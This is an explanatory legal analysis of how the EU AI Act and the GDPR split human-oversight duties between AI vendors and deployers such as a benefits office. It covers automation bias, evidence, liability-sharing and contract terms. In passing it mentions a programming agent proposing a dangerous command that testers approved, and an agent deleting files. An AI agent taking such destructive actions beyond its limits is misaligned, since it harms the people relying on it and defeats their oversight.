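DIN's August 2026 draft on human oversight sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also covers cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time, a common problem with AI agents. For measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, DIN lists a clause on limits to the remaining risk. Such a limit could stop a provider from selling a system with a serious known fault and relying on the customer's staff to catch it.

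CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced a different standard, which helps organisations manage AI systems throughout their life cycle and covers human oversight among other subjects. The announcement said the Commission was expected to publish the reference later in 2026.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidance on which systems are high-risk, how to divide responsibilities along the supply chain and what counts as a substantial modification. The guidance on responsibilities could help with questions such as the benefits office's caseload, though only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

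### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be meaningful. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

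In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, calculating a score can itself count as the automated decision if the loan decision depends decisively on that score, even if an employee has the power to decide otherwise. A company that only supplies a score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when another company's employee approves or refuses the loan.

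Responsibility under the GDPR depends on who is the controller of the personal data, not on who built the interface. SCHUFA was a controller because it processed people's data for its own scoring business. A benefits office that runs a vendor's software on its own claims would normally be the controller. A vendor that only supplies the software has no influence over how the office uses the data. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the office and the vendor would not usually be joint controllers without a specific contractual arrangement, even though the AI Act gives both oversight duties.

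They also argue that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make what the GDPR counts as an automated decision. Suppose the vendor warns caseworkers about automation bias, and the office trains them and gives them authority to change payments. If the caseworkers still accept almost every proposal within ten seconds, the software may in effect be deciding the claims. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reported that negotiations were still under way when the AI Act amendments took effect.

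### Who has to prevent automation bias?

The AI Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias, and only in Article 14, among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier call the resulting division of responsibility asymmetric. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and the deployer controls many of its causes.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose a reading of the Act that would reduce this gap. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the "necessary" competence, training and support. They argue that if legislators considered automation bias important enough to mention in Article 14, it should help determine what is necessary. Deployers would then have to make their staff aware of the bias to the extent that its causes are within the deployer's control. They consider this reading plausible but do not claim that the wording requires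 it.

The reading is convincing on training. An overseer who does not know that people tend to trust software too much arguably lacks the competence to oversee it. A deployer's lawyer could reply that legislators discussed giving deployers a larger role in oversight but did not include it in Article 14, and that a company should not face a large fine for breaking a duty the Act does not spell out. The amended literacy duty also gives deployers some support, because it expressly does not guarantee what any individual knows.

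The reading does less to address workload. An office could teach caseworkers about automation bias and then give them 200 claims to check in an afternoon, which would leave them aware of the problem but without time to act on it. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time, but Article 26 also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that lighter workloads can reduce the bias without raising awareness of it, and they criticise the Act for focusing on awareness.

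Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's duty requires more than putting a notice on the screen. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nobody's behaviour would not be enough. They also warn that providers may encourage overseers to reject too many results. For example, a vendor could protect itself by labelling every proposed payment as doubtful, leaving the office and its applicants to deal with the consequences of unnecessary changes.

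Some tools may avoid these duties. A provider can decide for itself that a system in an area such as education or credit scoring poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a reviewer follow such a system anyway, and no authority checks the provider's decision before the product goes on sale.

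### Why one decision proves little

Even if both sides have a duty to prevent automation bias, an applicant who loses a benefit may struggle to prove that it occurred. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision is rarely enough evidence, because people also make mistakes for other reasons. Proving bias usually takes many decisions, and often an experiment.

Suppose caseworkers decide 100 difficult claims without software and get 10 of them wrong. When the software proposes the wrong payment for 100 similar claims, they get 30 wrong. The software's advice accounts for roughly 20 of the 30 mistakes, but nobody can tell which 20. A court deciding what was more likely than not might accept that the advice caused a particular applicant's loss, since the chance is about two in three. If the caseworkers had got only 15 claims wrong with the software, the chance would be one in three and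 the applicant would probably lose the case.

The court would need both error rates to reason this way, and few organisations measure them. A joint test could measure both if some caseworkers decided the same claims without the software's proposals. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-creating the conditions after a dispute has begun would usually be too expensive and slow. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the training, the instructions and the logs. A log showing that a caseworker approved 300 claims in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, would be good evidence of poor attention, though not necessarily of what caused it.

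They suggest that standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that organisations must keep their knowledge up to date. Testing each oversight arrangement might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators and standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system, given the cost.

### Should providers carry the main duty?

A provider can fix a confusing screen once for every customer. Otherwise, 200 offices using the same software might each need a training course on how to work around the fault. The provider also knows more about how its system fails, and is more likely to employ people who can design a test. If the provider did this work, small deployers, such as a charity with three caseworkers, could buy a product without becoming experts in human factors. The FDA already takes a similar approach to medical devices.

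However, a good product can perform badly after a customer configures it, as the Leapfrog results showed. A provider that had to answer for every customer's staff might also write instructions that few could follow, such as requiring ten minutes of expert review for each result. If an error got through, the provider could then blame the customer for not following the instructions. To avoid this, authorities could ask providers for evidence that typical customers can follow their instructions.

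### Should deployers answer for their own decisions?

The benefits office chose to use AI, knows its applicants and decides how much time caseworkers have. Applicants know which office refused their claim but may never have heard of the vendor. If the office is responsible, applicants have an obvious place to complain, and the office has a reason to buy software that its staff can oversee. Vendors would then have to compete on how well their products help people detect errors. The GDPR already takes a similar approach by making the controller primarily responsible.

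That kind of competition requires buyers to know how products perform and have a realistic alternative, and often they have neither. Hold-harmless clauses have left hospitals responsible for software errors that clinicians had little chance of seeing. Workday's defence in *Mobley*, that employers made the decisions, could similarly leave employers responsible. A deployer can reasonably answer for workload, training and its choice of product, but it cannot manage a fault the provider has kept from it.

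### Should both answer for the joint result?

Oversight depends on both the interface and the people using it, so the law could make both organisations responsible for how many errors get through. An applicant who lost €10,000 could claim the full amount from either organisation, and the two would then divide the cost. The applicant would not have to prove whether a cluttered screen or a heavy workload caused the mistake. The vendor and the office are much better placed to find out, and each would have a reason to keep good records.

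This protects the applicant, but it doesn't guarantee better oversight. If the two sides share the harm in fixed proportions, neither may invest, as the earlier investment example showed. The division therefore needs to depend on what each side did. If the office exceeded an agreed caseload and the vendor supplied an adequate screen, the office should bear most of the cost. Vendors might also refuse to sell to small customers whose staff they couldn't check, or charge them more.

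A narrower version would require the two organisations to arrange a joint test before using a system that could do serious harm, and to repeat the test after important changes. Each would remain responsible for fixing the part it controls. This would fill the main gap in the AI Act without making a vendor liable for every mistake by another organisation's employee. It would still be expensive, so it makes most sense for systems where an undetected error could ruin someone's health or finances.

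### Should the law rely less on individual overseers?

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that better duties for either side would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Worse, the promise of human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable and allow vendors and public agencies to avoid accountability for it.

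Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. The benefits office would first have to consider whether software should propose payments at all. If tests showed that caseworkers caught only 55% of serious errors, the office could not cite them as an adequate safeguard.

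Some tasks may be unsuitable for human checking however well the two organisations cooperate. This approach addresses that problem, which the other three mostly leave alone. The experiment in which most testers approved a programming agent's dangerous command suggests that such tasks may exist. Green's proposal also covers both organisations, because the agency would need the vendor's evidence to justify its purchase.

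Yet institutional review can't correct an individual wrong payment or stop an agent that is deleting files. It is also slow, and an update in March may change how a system approved in January behaves. Green designed the proposal for governments, and it is less clear who would give democratic approval to a private employer's hiring software. Reviewers can also overlook problems, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law showed. Institutional review is therefore better suited to deciding whether and how to use a system than to catching its individual errors.

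### What a contract can add

The vendor and its customer don't have to wait for the law to change. A contract can fill several of the gaps in the AI Act:

| Term | What the Act's articles on oversight provide | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Instructions that describe known limits and risks | Real examples for training, and news of faults that other customers find |
| Updates | Instructions that cover planned changes and maintenance | Notice of each update, with the errors it may introduce |
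| Logs | A duty for deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months | Access to logs on the vendor's servers, including what overseers saw |
| Testing | No right to a joint test | Test cases, a safe place to run them and permission to share results |
| Liability | No formula for dividing compensation between the two sides | Payment by each side for failures it could have prevented |

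Whether these terms are useful depends on their details. If an office needs three weeks to retrain its caseworkers but gets only one week's notice of an update, they will work with outdated training for two weeks. A contract could require 30 days' notice for changes that affect what overseers see or which errors they should expect, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The office could also ask to keep the old version until it has briefly tested the new one.

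The office and the vendor should share their logs with each other. The office needs to know what appeared on the screen when a caseworker missed an error, and the vendor needs to know why caseworkers rejected its proposals. Because the logs contain information about applicants and employees, the contract should limit who can see them and for what purpose. Otherwise, the office could discipline slow caseworkers using records meant for improving the screen.

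A liability clause can divide the cost of errors according to their causes. Suppose missed errors cost €100,000 in a year, and investigators attribute €20,000 to documents missing from the screen and €30,000 to caseloads above the agreed limit, but cannot explain the other €50,000. The vendor could pay for the missing documents, the office for the excessive caseloads, and each for half of the unexplained amount. The vendor would then pay €45,000 and the office €55,000. Each would save money by fixing the problems it causes, but splitting the unexplained amount gives them a weaker incentive to look for its causes.

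Public bodies in the EU can start from voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists working with the Commission updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses require the supplier to build in oversight measures or identify them for the buyer, much as Article 14 does, and they provide for audits of the supplier's compliance. A buyer could extend the audit clause to cover a joint test with its own staff. The clauses leave liability to the main contract, so a buyer that adopted them without further negotiation could still end up with a hold-harmless clause.

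Article 25 also allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms, but only for providers and the companies that supply them with components. Similar terms for providers and deployers could be at least as useful, particularly for small customers that can't afford to negotiate. Small customers could also buy together. A large vendor is unlikely to change its standard contract for one charity, but it might agree to give a group of 50 advance notice of updates and one shared test.

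A contract binds only the organisations that sign it. It can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it generally can't remove their duties to regulators or prevent a harmed applicant from suing. The applicant is unlikely to have seen the contract and had no say in how it divided the work.
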